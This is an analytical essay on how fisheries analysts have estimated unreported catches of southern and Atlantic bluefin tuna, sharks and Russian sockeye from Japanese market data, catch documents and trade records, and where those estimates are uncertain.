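The tag survey is much better evidence than a rounded guess, but it may have missed fish caught in earlier years. Japan made tags compulsory only in April 2006, so a tuna caught in 2005 and sold in late 2007 would normally have had no tag to read. If traders were still selling older stock in 2007, some of the fish counted toward the 2006 catch were caught before 2006. Each additional 10% of 2007 sales from earlier catches would lower the 2006 gap by about 680 tonnes and raise the gaps for earlier years.

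The method also needs time, because the last fish from a catch reach the market two years later. When Phillips and Begg wrote in 2009, they had all three years of sales only for the 2006 catch. For 2007 and 2008 they assumed that the catch would sell in the same pattern as in 2006, when 10% went in the year of capture, 84% the year after and 6% the year after that. (These shares differ from 7, 86 and 7 because they describe where one year's catch went, and total sales were falling.)

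| Year of catch | Estimated catch, cases 1 and 2 (t) | Reported (t) | Gap, cases 1 and 2 (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 6,950 and 7,777 | 4,312 | 2,638 and 3,465 |
| 2007 | 5,967 and 6,751 | 3,054 | 2,913 and 3,697 |
| 2008 | 4,179 and 4,733 | 3,132 | 1,047 and 1,601 |

The 2008 row is close to guesswork. In case 1, the calculation could assign only 418 tonnes to the 2008 catch, and the analysts multiplied that by ten, assuming that 10% of the catch sold in its first year. If the share were 12%, the estimate would be 3,483 tonnes and the gap 351. If it were 8%, the gap would be about 2,090. The 2007 gap is more reliable, because sales in 2007 and 2008 should already have included about 94% of that year's catch.

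### The two double-counting cases

The panel's two cases differ only in how much double counting they remove. Case 1 removes fish sold again after processing and fish resold in a second market, while case 2 removes only fish sold again after processing. Across all the markets, the panel estimated double counting at about 12% of sales in case 1 and 4% in case 2.

Case 2 deducts less from the sales total, so it gives a larger catch and a larger gap. For 2006 sales, the deduction for double counting falls from 450 tonnes to 121 in Tokyo and from 488 to 129 in Yaizu. The import deduction rises slightly because it is 5% of a larger remainder. After the adjustment for off-market sales, the totals are 6,873 tonnes for Tokyo and 701 for Yaizu. Scaling these up to the other markets, converting to whole weight and adding exports gives 11,109 tonnes sold in 2006.

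The same steps give sales of 7,589 tonnes for 2007 and 6,761 tonnes for 2008. Assigning the fish to the year they were caught means summing 778, 6,527 and 473 tonnes, for a total of 7,777, which leaves a gap of 3,465 tonnes. Every other input is identical, so the extra 827 tonnes come entirely from the double-counting assumption.

More than half of that difference, about 455 tonnes, comes from Yaizu, although Yaizu's frozen sales were only about a ninth of Tokyo's in 2006. The panel treated almost two-thirds of Yaizu's sales as duplicates in case 1, which left too little to affect the estimate much, but only 17% in case 2.

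A high figure for Yaizu is plausible. Phillips and Begg class it as a production market, close to where fish come ashore, and Tokyo as a consumer market. Some of the fish sold at Yaizu will therefore have gone on to other markets. If those markets recorded the fish again, case 1 is more realistic in principle and case 2 is better suited as an upper bound.

The 64.5% figure may still be wrong. The panel used different methods for different markets, and Clarke found these methods confusing, subjective and hard to replicate. She also notes that a later study could not revisit all the markets the panel had surveyed. The two cases show how far the panel's members disagreed about one input. They do not give an error range for the whole estimate, because both use the same values for the imported share, the off-market share and the lag.

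### Adding 15% or dividing by 0.85

Phillips and Begg are inconsistent about the off-market step. In their methods they write that they added 15% because the panel assumed an "additional 15%" of the fish sold in the markets, but in their tables they add 15/85, or 17.6%.

Suppose Japanese boats supply 100 tonnes, of which 85 go through the wholesale markets. Dividing 85 by 0.85 gives the full 100 tonnes, while adding 15% to 85 gives 97.75 and misses 2.25 tonnes. The tables are right if the panel meant that 15% of all Japanese-caught fish bypassed the markets, and the text is right if it meant that off-market sales equalled 15% of market sales.

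Clarke read the panel's report and gives its assumption as 85% inside the markets and 15% outside, which supports the arithmetic in the tables. For Tokyo in 2006, the literal wording would add 829 tonnes instead of 976. Carried through all three years of sales, it would reduce the case 1 gap by about 155 tonnes, to roughly 2,480. (The conversion factor happens to be 1.15 as well, but it has nothing to do with this 15%.)

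The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the share of fish that bypassed the markets, the assumption that Polacheck and Davies singled out. If that share were 25% instead of 15%, the estimated catch for 2006 would be about 7,870 tonnes and the gap about 3,560 tonnes, larger than the case 2 gap.

### How much each input matters

The inputs differ greatly in their effect on the result, and some of the least certain matter more than better-known ones. Clarke tested this with the values Japan used for 2019, which gave 3,701 tonnes of Japanese-caught fish. She lowered one input at a time by a fifth.

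| Input lowered by a fifth | Result (t) | Change from 3,701 t |
|---|---|---|
| Share sold through Tokyo and Yaizu (p) | 4,584 | +883 |
| Share sold inside the wholesale markets (r) | 4,584 | +883 |
| Conversion factor (c) | 2,999 | −702 |
| Tokyo sales (To) | 3,108 | −593 |
| Imported share | 4,060 | +359 |
| Farmed share | 3,921 | +220 |
| Double-counted share | 3,827 | +126 |
| Yaizu sales (Ya) | 3,594 | −107 |
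| Exports (E) | 3,667 | −34 |

The calculation divides by the two shares at the top, so changing either one affects the estimate for nearly all the fish, and both came from the panel's judgement. The conversion factor affects the whole estimate too, but is probably better known. Double counting ranks low here only because a change of one-fifth is small for it. Moving from case 1 to case 2 cuts double counting by about two-thirds.

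The order changes if the question is whether there was a gap at all in 2006. If Tokyo and Yaizu were the only wholesale markets that sold southern bluefin, and no fish bypassed them, p and r would both be 1, the most favourable values possible for Japan. The case 1 estimate would then fall to about 4,675 tonnes, which is still about 360 tonnes more than the reported catch, so the scaling-up accounts for most of the gap but not all of it.

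Imports could account for the rest. The panel assumed that foreign boats had caught only 5% of the wild frozen fish at the auctions. With the other case 1 values unchanged, a share of 30% would reduce the 2006 gap from 2,638 tonnes to about 820, and a share of about 41% would close it. Japan's surveyors counted a foreign share of 29% to 47% at the Tokyo auctions, but they did not start until December 2007.

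Phillips and Begg kept the 5%, even though Japan had told the commission in October 2008 that the imported and farmed shares had both grown. They accepted that the panel's values, based on 2005 data, might need revising after Japan's new controls. But Japan had not disclosed how it surveyed the wholesalers, and it had left the off-market share at 15%, which they thought very unlikely if the mix of fish inside the markets had changed. They also suspected that an import share above 30% would imply more foreign fish in the markets than Japan's customs had recorded entering the country.

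## When the market estimate stopped working

Japan and Australia kept applying the formula to each year's sales for more than a decade after 2006, but they never agreed on its inputs. In 2021 the CCSBT commissioned a new study to update the inputs and extend the method to every member's catch. Clarke, who carried out the study, instead advised the commission in August 2022 to stop using the formula, because nobody could determine enough of the inputs for the result to be reliable.

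### Two results from the same sales

The problem was already visible in 2009, when Phillips and Begg kept the panel's values for the farmed and foreign shares although Japan had raised them. Their estimate and Japan's started from the same 4,587 tonnes of frozen southern bluefin sold in Tokyo and Yaizu in 2008.

| Input for 2008 sales | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed fish | 6.48% of Tokyo's sales, none of Yaizu's | 35.64% |
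| Foreign share of the wild fish | 5% | 30.48% |
| Double-counted fish (case 1) | 6.7% of Tokyo's sales, 64.5% of Yaizu's | 11.82% overall |
| Share of Japanese-caught fish sold through the wholesale markets | 85% | 85% |
| Japanese-caught fish sold, whole weight | 5,970 t | about 2,870 t |

(Japan's total is the result of putting the inputs that Clarke lists for it through the formula.)

Japan's two changes cut the estimate by half. Australia objected that Japan had not changed the 85% figure, and the 2006 catch shows how much that matters. The table below is only illustrative because it combines values from different years. The 30% is close to Japan's early auction counts, and the 61% is the in-market share that Japan calculated for 2020.

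| Foreign share | Share sold through the wholesale markets | Estimated 2006 catch (t) | Gap (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 6,950 | 2,638 |
| 30% | 85% | about 5,130 | about 820 |
| 5% | 61% | about 9,670 | about 5,360 |
| 30% | 61% | about 7,130 | about 2,820 |

Raising the foreign share to 30% removes about a quarter of the fish, and lowering the in-market share to 61% adds about 39%. The two changes almost cancel out, so the gap stays close to its original size. Updating only the foreign share can shrink the gap by two-thirds, while updating only the in-market share can double it.

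Japan may have had an innocent reason for revising the inputs it did. Surveyors can read tags at an auction, and wholesalers know which of their fish came from farms, but fish that bypass the markets leave no public record. Phillips and Begg proposed that the members revise four proportions together, including the off-market shares of both Japanese and imported fish, but the members did not. Japan's papers still used 85% for 2020. An Australian paper on 2013 sales used a foreign share of 13% for Tokyo, taken from a single market visit in July 2014.

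Later evidence suggests that each country was right about the input it cared about. Customs records are consistent with Japan's higher foreign share, which Phillips and Begg doubted. Japan's inputs for 2010, with a foreign share of 45%, imply about 1,400 tonnes of foreign wild fish in the wholesale markets. That year, customs recorded about 1,900 tonnes of frozen southern bluefin from countries other than Australia, which is excluded because its frozen fish mostly come from farms.

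The 85% figure did not hold up. Japan has surveyed traders since 2009, and the in-market share it calculated from their answers was never above 77% and fell as low as 48% in 2018.

Applying Japan's farmed and foreign shares to the 2007 and 2008 sales, and leaving the 2006 sales unchanged, cuts the 2006 gap from 2,638 tonnes to about 110. It rises to about 570 tonnes if the in-market share was 77%, and to about 1,840 if it was 61%. The available data can't narrow this range much further.

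### Why Clarke gave up on the formula

Japan updated the formula's farmed and foreign shares every year, but by 2020 it had not changed the share of sales at Tokyo and Yaizu, the in-market share, the double-counting rate or the conversion factor since 2006. Clarke thought the conversion factor was probably still fine, but everyone she interviewed agreed that the market conditions behind the other three had changed considerably.

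The results had become implausible. By Japan's own calculation, the market estimate was 3,761 tonnes above the country's landings in 2004 and 2,300 tonnes below them in 2019. Japan blamed the outdated inputs and saw no evidence of underreporting. But if the estimate can miss 2,300 tonnes of declared fish, it could also miss a similar amount of undeclared fish.

The inputs were hard to update. Japan had collected a newer figure for the share of sales at Tokyo and Yaizu, 84% to 87% instead of 79%, which lowers the estimate. Its newer figures for the in-market share raise the estimate, but Clarke found a flaw in how Japan had calculated them. They come from a survey of whom traders sold fish to. If a dealer inside the market sells to a restaurant, the survey counts an off-market sale, even though the market's statistics already include the fish. The true in-market share is therefore probably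 higher than the survey figures, but nobody knows by how much.

Double counting was worse, because there were no new data and Clarke discovered a kind that the panel had not considered. Traders told her that a seller who dislikes the auction price may buy the fish back and auction it again. Some said the same fish could be sold as many as seven times. Each sale may add the fish's weight to the market statistics again, but the traders could not say how often sellers do this or whether the statistics include every resale.

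These accounts come from the industry that the formula was meant to check, but the practice makes commercial sense. Buy-backs could explain the whole 2006 gap only if the fish left after the panel's deductions appeared in the statistics 1.6 times on average. They would have to be very common for that, but a lower rate could still explain a good part of the gap.

The CCSBT secretariat looked for buy-backs in Japan's auction surveys. Of about 62,000 complete tag numbers, some 3,000 appeared more than once, but most of the repeats were on the same day and were probably clerical errors. Only a few tags appeared on different dates. This is weak evidence that buy-backs are rare, because surveyors attend only about a tenth of the Tokyo auctions, so the chance that they see both sales of a fish auctioned twice is about 1 in 100.

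Meanwhile, a shrinking share of the fish passed through monitored markets. In 2010, sales at Tokyo and Yaizu equalled 94% of the wild southern bluefin that official documents showed entering Japan, but by 2020 they equalled 55%. The 2010 figure may be too high because the documentation scheme was new and may have missed some fish, and the 2020 figure may be too low because the pandemic left more fish in cold storage. Still, the ratio had already fallen to 62% in 2019.

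To test how these uncertainties add up, Clarke ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. She varied five inputs at once, first within fairly tight ranges and then within loose ones.

| Input | Value in use | Tight range | Loose range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales at Tokyo and Yaizu | 0.79 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.67–0.88 |
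| Share sold through the wholesale markets | 0.85 | 0.70–0.93 | 0.48–0.97 |
| Double-counted share | 0.12 | 0.04–0.30 | 0.01–0.57 |
| Farmed share | 0.21–0.37, by year | 0.24–0.33 | 0.06–0.35 |
| Foreign share | 0.29–0.46, by year | 0.32–0.42 | 0.06–0.44 |

(Each range covers 95% of the values drawn.)

The results varied by up to 2,000 tonnes with the tight ranges and up to 5,000 with the loose ones. Japan landed only about 3,600 tonnes in 2014, so even 2,000 tonnes is more than half of that year's landings. Clarke also checked whether the upper end of each year's results exceeded Japan's landings, which would allow for unreported catch. It exceeded them only in 2014 with the tight ranges, by 84 tonnes, but every year with the loose ranges, often by thousands of tonnes.

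She chose these ranges for illustration, so they don't measure the formula's actual error. But the loose ones are not absurd, since their lowest in-market share, 0.48, is the share Japan calculated for 2018.

Clarke planned to ask traders for realistic ranges, but they declined, saying they understood only their own business. She could have set the ranges by judgement, but choosing different ones could give almost any result. She thought the managers should make such choices and that a scientist should not present them as data.

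### Tags, landings and documents

Clarke preferred checks made closer to the boat, which had improved since 2006. Japan's tags and port inspections, which began that year, cover its own fleet. The catch documentation scheme (CDS), which began in 2010, covers the fleets of all members.

Under the CDS, each fish gets a numbered tag, and a tagging form records the tag number, the fish's weight and where it came from. A catch monitoring form covers the consignment, and an official must validate it. A company that exports the fish after landing it, or re-exports it from another country, needs another form that refers to the catch monitoring form. The importing country sends a copy of its paperwork to the CCSBT secretariat.

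The secretariat can then check whether the exports under a monitoring form add up to more fish than the form covered. A surplus means that somebody has added fish or made a mistake. The check is difficult because one re-export form may draw on several monitoring forms. The secretariat stopped reporting these checks after 2014 and resumed only recently.

According to Japan's entry in CCSBT's *Annual Report to the Compliance Committee and the Extended Commission* (2025), Japanese boats must land all their southern bluefin in Japan, where the number of designated ports has grown from eight to ten. Officials investigate further if the weight at the quay differs from the catch document by more than 2%. Japan reported catching 6,599 of the 7,533 tonnes available to it in the season that ended in March 2025. With more than 900 tonnes of unused quota, the fleet has much less reason to hide fish than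 it had in the 1990s.

All of this depends on Japan's government inspecting its own fleet honestly. The market formula's basic data, by contrast, came from people with no stake in the quota. Clarke's interviews and site visits suggested that Japan controls landings strictly, but Japan did not give her the landings data, so her assessment rests largely on what she saw and was told.

Inspection is weaker for foreign fish. From 2022 to 2024, foreign vessels carrying southern bluefin made 17 landings or transfers in Japanese ports, and Japan inspected two of them. Inspectors found no infringements, but two inspections are too few to show much. To cover fish that reach Japan in containers without a landing inspection, Clarke recommended that every country receiving southern bluefin apply the same minimum inspection standards, undergo audits and report its landings to the secretariat.

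### Watching whether two series agree

Clarke recommended using the remaining market data in an approach called "correspondences", which Japan had first proposed in 2019. An analyst takes two related records, such as customs entries and catch documents, and checks whether the relation between them stays stable from year to year. The two figures don't have to be equal, but if their ratio has been close to 0.9 for years and suddenly drops to 0.6, someone should find out why.

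This avoids the inputs that made the formula unreliable, because a constant error, such as a market that always misses 10% of the fish, does not change the ratio. That is also its main weakness, because a fleet that hides the same share of its catch every year leaves the ratio stable and goes unnoticed. Clarke accepted that correspondences could not support action against a particular country, though she thought the formula could not either.

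Her first example compares two measures of the foreign share of frozen wild southern bluefin in Japan. One comes from the CDS and divides imports by imports plus Japan's own landings. The other comes from tags that surveyors read at the Tokyo auctions.

| Year | Foreign share in the CDS | Foreign share at auction |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 45.1% | 44.0% |
| 2011 | 41.3% | 44.7% |
| 2012 | 46.2% | 35.4% |
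| 2013 | 43.2% | 46.5% |
| 2014 | 46.6% | 43.4% |
| 2015 | 37.2% | 35.1% |
| 2016 | 29.9% | 30.2% |
| 2017 | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| 2018 | 22.5% | 28.7% |
| 2019 | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| 2020 | 26.4% | 25.4% |

Over the eleven years, the documents average 36.1% and the auction surveys 35.3%. Both series fall by more than a third, which Clarke attributes to Japan's growing catch. The two agree closely enough that she suggested using the documents instead of the auction surveys.

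The comparison can also provide some evidence of unreported catch. If Japanese boats sold undocumented fish at the auctions, those fish would be counted there but not in the CDS, so the foreign share should be lower at auction. The largest difference in that direction was in 2012. Explaining it would take about 1,100 tonnes of undocumented Japanese fish, on top of documented landings of 1,962 tonnes. But in 2011 and 2013 the foreign share was higher at auction, so sampling error is a more likely explanation than a single year of heavy underreporting.

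This check would miss fish without tags. Japan groups fish of unknown origin with fish from Australia and New Zealand, which count as foreign, so an untagged Japanese tuna would raise the foreign share instead of lowering it. Clarke saw three untagged fish out of 68 at a Yaizu auction in May 2022. They may not be suspicious, since the rules require a domestic fish to keep its tag only until its first sale.

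### The 2025 analysis

In 2023 the members approved Japan's proposal for regular market analyses, and the secretariat has repeated them every year since. *Secretariat's Japanese Market Analyses 2025* (CCSBT, 2025), the latest, went to the Compliance Committee's meeting in Bali from 2 to 4 October 2025 (CCSBT, 2025).

Its figures for 2024 can extend the series above. The foreign share of frozen wild fish works out to about 24% in the CDS and 31% in the tag surveys at the Tokyo and Yaizu markets. (In the CDS, for example, imports were 62.19% of all the fish entering Japan, and frozen wild fish were 18.87% of those imports, or 11.7% of the total. Japanese boats landed another 37.8%, so the foreign share is 11.7 / 49.5, or about 24%.) The seven-point difference is within the range of earlier years, and hidden but tagged Japanese fish would make the foreign share lower in the tag surveys than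 in the CDS, not higher.

Other comparisons in the analysis are less reassuring. Catch documents showed 6,765 tonnes of southern bluefin going from Australia to Japan in 2024, but Japanese customs recorded 5,894. For Korea, the documents showed 945 tonnes and customs recorded 1,122. The secretariat reports both discrepancies without explaining them. The Korean discrepancy deserves more attention because customs recorded more fish than the documents did in 2022, 2023 and 2024, by about 570 tonnes in total. Some of this could be fish that left in one year and arrived in the next, but those delays should mostly cancel out over three years.

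Some old errors remain. Exporters were still recording frozen Australian fish as fresh in 2024, and the secretariat suggested comparing only the combined total in future. Tags have become easier to read for most members, but the share of Australian tags with a readable number fell from 99% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Many had torn off, probably because crews attached them to the soft middle of the fin instead of its base. Because the secretariat had limited resources, it also asked the committee whether to repeat the full analysis in 2026 or drop some comparisons.

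### Where the documents are weakest

CCSBT (2025) summarised the main compliance concerns for the same meeting. The first three, though not formally ranked, are Indonesia's past overcatch, its transfers of fish at sea, and South Africa's failure to show that it was carrying out a plan to correct its reporting.

Indonesia exceeded its limits in 2019 and 2020 by a combined 457 tonnes and is making up the excess by 2026. Its reported catch in 2024 was only 20 tonnes below its limit, but it submitted some of its small-scale catch reports late and on the wrong year's forms. About a fifth of its re-export forms that year had the problem described above, in which more fish leave under a document than it originally covered. For a fleet this close to its limit, such errors could hide an overcatch.

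For South Africa, the CDS implied a catch 46% higher than the country had reported. Most of the difference came from the conversion factor for one form of processed fish. The CCSBT's default was 1.8, but South Africa weighed 6,216 fish and calculated 1.28. With the lower factor, the difference is 8%, or less than 20 tonnes. South Africa has also submitted three different documents with the same number.

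In 2024, members most often broke the requirement to send the secretariat import copies, which four members failed to do. Without those copies, nobody can compare what an exporter says it sent with what an importer says it received.

The commission has agreed to replace the paper forms with an electronic CDS, which was not yet in use in October 2025. An importing country will be able to see each tag's number, the month and area of the catch, and the type of fishing gear (CCSBT, 2025). This should make it easier to match re-exports with the original documents, and an electronic form can presumably reject a number that has already been used. It can't detect a false species or weight entered at sea. Observers of transfers between ships still have trouble identifying species, because frozen, gutted tuna of different species are almost impossible to tell apart in photographs. The secretariat has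 recommended keeping southern bluefin separate during transfers and considering genetic test kits.

More of the southern bluefin catch now goes to the United States and China, neither of which belongs to the CCSBT. The share of the members' documented catch that entered Japan fell from 90% in 2020 to 79% in 2024. Exports to the United States rose from 797 tonnes in 2022 to 1,268 in 2024, and exports to China rose from about 158 tonnes in 2023 to 909 in 2024. The United States voluntarily sends the secretariat its import records, but the secretariat wants China to participate more in the documentation scheme. Chinese longliners also work in areas where other fleets catch southern bluefin, and if they sell any at home, Japan's markets and customs records will not show it.

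## Working back from trade records

Some southern bluefin now bypasses Japan, but most of it still crosses a border, and customs officers on both sides should record it. An analyst can add up these records, convert the weights and estimate the catch without knowing how often dealers resell a fish at auction. The method suits species that the fishing countries mostly export.

### Matching the two sides of a shipment

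A shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' trade records. If Italy records an export of one tonne of bluefin fillets to Japan, Japan should record an import of one tonne from Italy. Statisticians call such pairs mirror statistics. The comparison of Korean catch documents with Japanese customs entries for southern bluefin was a similar check.

To get from these records to a catch, the analyst has to:

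1. Collect import and export records for all the countries that trade much of the species.
2. Match each entry with its mirror entry in the partner country, and decide which to use if they differ.
3. Convert product weight to whole weight.
4. Remove re-exports, so that a tuna that goes from Spain to France and on to Japan counts once.
5. Assign the fish to the year of capture, add any that never crossed a border, and subtract the reported catch (for the gap) or the quota (for the overcatch).

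Step 2 is difficult because mirror entries can disagree. Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila (2013) give several reasons in *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean*. Fish may leave in one quarter and arrive in the next, or spoil on the way. Clerks make mistakes, and one country may file bluefin fillets under a general code for fish fillets. Some discrepancies are deliberate, since an exporter may want to conceal catch above the quota and an importer may want to avoid a tariff.

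When the two figures differed, the three economists tried using the larger one, the average of the two, and the importer's alone. In this invented example, 500 tonnes actually cross the border over two quarters.

| What went wrong | Exporter's entries (t) | Importer's entries (t) | Larger figure | Average | Imports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter left out 100 t | 200 + 200 | 250 + 250 | 500 | 450 | 500 |
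| Importer left out 100 t | 250 + 250 | 200 + 200 | 500 | 450 | 400 |
| 100 t sailed in one quarter and arrived in the next | 300 + 200 | 200 + 300 | 600 | 500 | 500 |

Taking the larger figure gives the right total whichever side hid the fish, but it counts a shipment twice if the ship sails in March and docks in April. Careless weighing also inflates the total, because this method always keeps the higher of the two numbers. The importer's figure is right in the first and last rows and is wrong only when the importer is at fault.

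### Counting sharks by their fins

Official figures for shark catches were so poor that even a rough estimate could improve on them. Many countries did not record shark catches by species, and crews often kept only the fins, the most valuable part, and threw the bodies overboard. But most fins went to a few markets, above all Hong Kong.

*Global Estimates of Shark Catches Using Trade Records From Commercial Markets* (Clarke, McAllister and colleagues, 2006) starts from the records of Hong Kong's fin auctions. Traders sort fins by Chinese trade name, size and position on the body, so the researchers used genetic tests to find out which species each name covered. They estimated how many fins of each kind the auctions sold, then scaled up to Hong Kong's whole trade and from there to the world's. Dividing by the number of such fins on each shark gives the number of sharks, so 200 pectoral fins,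 at two per shark, mean 100 sharks. Fin size gives the sharks' approximate length and weight.

Nobody knew these multipliers exactly, so the group used a Bayesian model, which takes a range of plausible values for each uncertain input and calculates the resulting range of estimates. The median estimate was 38 million sharks a year, with a range of 26 million to 73 million. By weight, the median was about 1.7 million tonnes, with a range of about 1.2 million to 2.3 million.

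Clarke and colleagues estimated that the weight of sharks in the fin trade was three to four times the catch in FAO's database, the only global one. That is their median estimate, and even the bottom of their range is at least twice the reported catch. The multipliers could therefore be wrong by a good deal and the official figures would still have missed a large part of the catch.

The gap between the fin-based estimate and reported landings is poor evidence of lawbreaking. Landing statistics count what crews bring ashore, so they may properly leave out a shark whose body went overboard, while the fin-based estimate counts the whole animal. Whether the catch was legal hardly matters for the stock. The number of blue sharks in the trade was close to, or possibly above, the largest catch the species could sustain.

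### Russian sockeye in Japan

*Trading Tails* (Clarke, 2007) relied more on customs records than the shark study, which relied heavily on auctions. Clarke wrote it for TRAFFIC, a network that monitors the wildlife trade, and compared the sockeye salmon that Russia reported catching with the Russian sockeye in East Asian markets. Japan was the obvious market to examine because China imported only about 3% as much Russian sockeye as Japan did, and South Korea's customs recorded less than 100 tonnes a year.

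In each of the five years she examined, Japan recorded importing more Russian sockeye than Russia recorded exporting. In three of those years, Japan's imports exceeded Russia's reported catch. Fish left over from the previous season could explain one such year, but not easily three.

Clarke then built two Bayesian models, one based mainly on imports and one on market data. In both, the traded amounts exceeded the reported catch by a statistically significant margin in 2005, and there was strong evidence that they also did in 2003 and 2004. The median excess for these years was 8,000 to 15,000 tonnes, worth $40 million to $76 million. The traded amounts were 150% to 190% of the reported catch, which implies a reported catch of about 16,000 tonnes a year.

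She considered this close to earlier estimates, which put illegal and unreported catches in the Russian Far East at 40% to 60% above the official figures. Her estimate was 50% to 90% above, so the two ranges overlap only between 50% and 60%. There is good evidence that catches exceeded the official figures, but the size of the excess is less certain.

Because both models found the excess, Clarke inferred that the fish arrived on cargo ships. Fishing boats that landed salmon directly in Japan could have added to the market without adding to imports. If she was right, Japanese customs recorded fish that Russian officials had missed or left out. Her data could not show whether the catch was illegal or merely unreported. Clarke and colleagues published a version of this work in the *ICES Journal of Marine Science* in 2009.

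A mirror check can fail completely when fish only passes through a country, as Russian salmon did in South Korea. Russia reported that a quarter of its seafood exports went there, but Korean customs recorded hardly any Russian salmon. Traders kept the fish in bonded warehouses, where goods are held duty-free and left out of customs statistics. Brokers there paid Russian companies in cash or barter and sold the fish on credit, often to Chinese factories. An analyst who compared Russia's exports with Korea's imports would wrongly conclude that the salmon had vanished.

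China imported nearly 140,000 tonnes of Russian chum and pink salmon in 2006, almost all of it for processing and re-export, mainly to the United States and Europe. Adding China's imports to those of the United States and Europe would therefore count much of the same salmon twice.

### From bluefin fillets to a catch

The most fully explained trade estimate is for Atlantic bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. The RFMO for this stock, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), had long set quotas above what its scientists advised. According to Gagern and colleagues, it then cut them from 36,000 tonnes in 2006 to less than 13,000 in 2011. To find out whether the catch had fallen too, the researchers took monthly trade records for 25 countries from 2005 to early 2012, grouped them by quarter, and subtracted the quotas. The result, which they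 call a gap, is the catch above quota.

The first conversion is from product weight to whole weight. ICCAT publishes a factor for each type of product: 1.67 for fillets, 1.25 for dressed fish (gilled, gutted and partly beheaded) and 1.16 for fish that are only gilled and gutted. Most countries' records do not show the type of product, so the group used the mix in the records of Japan, which took about 80% of all imports.

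Of every 100 tonnes of bluefin that Japan imported, 64.7 were frozen fillets and 35.2 were recorded only as "fresh" or "frozen", with no indication of how much the crew had cut off. (The remaining 0.1 is due to rounding.) Multiplying the weight of the fillets by 1.67 gives 108.0 tonnes of whole fish. The whole weight of the other 35.2 tonnes depends on what one assumes about how the fish were cut.

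| If the unspecified fish were | Their factor | Their whole weight (t) | Total for 100 t of product (t) | Overall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1.00 | 35.2 | 143.2 | 1.43 |
| Gilled and gutted | 1.16 | 40.8 | 148.9 | 1.49 |
| Dressed | 1.25 | 44.0 | 152.0 | 1.52 |

The group thought it unlikely that anyone exports unprocessed bluefin, so the true factor should be nearer 1.5 than 1.43. But they preferred 1.45, to allow for other countries buying a different mix and to be cautious.

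Many of these tuna were fattened on farms like Australia's, so they weighed more at export than at capture. Because net boats supply the farms, the group used the net boats' share of each country's catch as the farmed share. Outside Croatia, their preferred assumption was that fish grew to 1.2 times their weight at capture. If 100 tonnes of product all came from such a farm, the catch would be 100 × 1.45 ÷ 1.2, or about 121 tonnes.

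Croatian farms start with smaller fish, which may legally weigh as little as 8 kilograms, and keep them longer. With a growth factor of 2.5, the same 100 tonnes of product would represent a catch of only 58 tonnes. Assuming the fish came from the wrong kind of farm would more than double or halve the estimate.

The growth figures are weak evidence. The growth factor for farms outside Croatia comes from more than 12,000 fish measured between 1995 and 2005, and was 1.16 before the group rounded it up to allow for better farming. For Croatia, published studies reported weight gains of 220% to 320% for larger fish and over 500% for the smallest, so the fish ended at three to six times their original weight. The group tried only factors of 2, 2.5 and 3, reasoning that some fish on Croatian farms came from Italy and France and were already large. One of the growth studies also warns against using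 its results to work out how much fish went into the cages, which is the calculation a trade estimate needs.

The correction for re-exports was cruder. Spain, France and Italy traded bluefin with one another as well as with Japan, and customs records do not distinguish new exports from re-exports. The group therefore replaced those three countries' import entries with an estimate of what people ate in the European fishing countries, set at 10% of the amount that went to Japan, the United States and South Korea. The 10% comes from press articles, campaign groups' statements and five anonymous interviews.

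The group then matched the exports to the year the fish were caught. It assigned exports from January to June to the previous year's catch, and Croatian exports to a catch two years earlier still. Some of the 2011 catch was still in cages when the analysis ended, so the group filled in the later exports with averages from previous years. Finally, it added recreational catches, which raised the total by about 1%.

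Farmers can disrupt this timetable by holding fish back. The estimated catch fell in 2009 and rose sharply in 2010, although the quota was shrinking. An industry contact told the group that tuna prices had collapsed in 2009 and farmers had kept their fish in the cages until prices recovered. Stockpiling makes the estimated catch too small in one year and too large in the next, so the total over several years is more reliable than the estimate for any single year.

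### The result depends on which customs office is right

Gagern and colleagues concluded that catches from 2008 to 2011 exceeded the quotas by 57%. For the whole period from 2005 to 2011 they give 44%. (Elsewhere in the paper they attach the 44% to 2005–2007 alone. Both cannot be right, since a 57% overcatch in the later years would pull the average for the whole period above 44%.)

To test the 57% figure, they recalculated it for every combination of three values for each of four uncertain inputs and the three ways of handling mirror entries, which gave 243 results. The table shows how the results divide.

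| If mirror entries differ, use | Overcatch, all combinations | Overcatch with the other inputs as in the 57% result |
|---|---|---|
| The larger figure | 46% to 84% | 57% |
| The average | 2% to 29% | 10% |
| Imports only | −11% to 11% | −4% |

The other assumptions affect the estimate much less. Changing the conversion factor to 1.4 or 1.5 moves it from 57% to 52% or 63%, respectively. Using different growth factors for farms outside Croatia gives between 53% and 60%, and doubling European consumption raises the estimate to 72%.

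The group preferred the larger figure because people have strong motives to underreport trade. This is a good reason to distrust the exporters, who may be hiding catch above the quota, but using only import records already avoids that problem. The difference between −4% and 57% must come from shipments for which the exporting country recorded more than the importing country.

Some importers may have avoided tariffs or filed fillets under a general code, and in those cases the larger figure is more accurate. But ships that arrived in the next quarter and ordinary weighing errors would produce the same difference even if no extra fish were caught. The group acknowledges both biases and says that combining the data by quarter reduces them, but it does not estimate how much bias remains.

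They also write that believing there was no overcatch requires a whole set of doubtful assumptions, including a conversion factor of only 1.4 and the highest growth rates. Their own results don't support this. With import records, their preferred conversion factor of 1.45 and their preferred 10% for European consumption, the catch stays within the quota at every growth rate they tried. The 57% figure differs only in the customs records used.

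Other evidence is divided too. An earlier trade analysis by the Pew Charitable Trusts put the overcatch at 31% in 2008, 75% in 2009 and 141% in 2010, while estimates based on fleet size reached 60% for the same years. ICCAT's scientists accepted that catches were far above the quota before 2007 but thought the excess was negligible afterwards. In one run of their 2008 assessment, they assumed a catch of 50,000 tonnes a year from 1998 to 2006 and 60,000 in 2007. In *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, Taylor, McAllister and colleagues (2011) used those figures but set the 2008 and 2009 catches equal to the quota because satellite monitoring of vessels seemed to have improved compliance.

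The stock later showed signs of rebuilding. According to *More landings for higher profit?*, a study of tuna prices, the eastern quota rose from 13,500 tonnes in 2014 to 23,655 in 2017. The signs of rebuilding are some evidence against a large, persistent overcatch, although a few good years for young fish could also have produced them. I would not treat the 57% as a measurement of overcatch.

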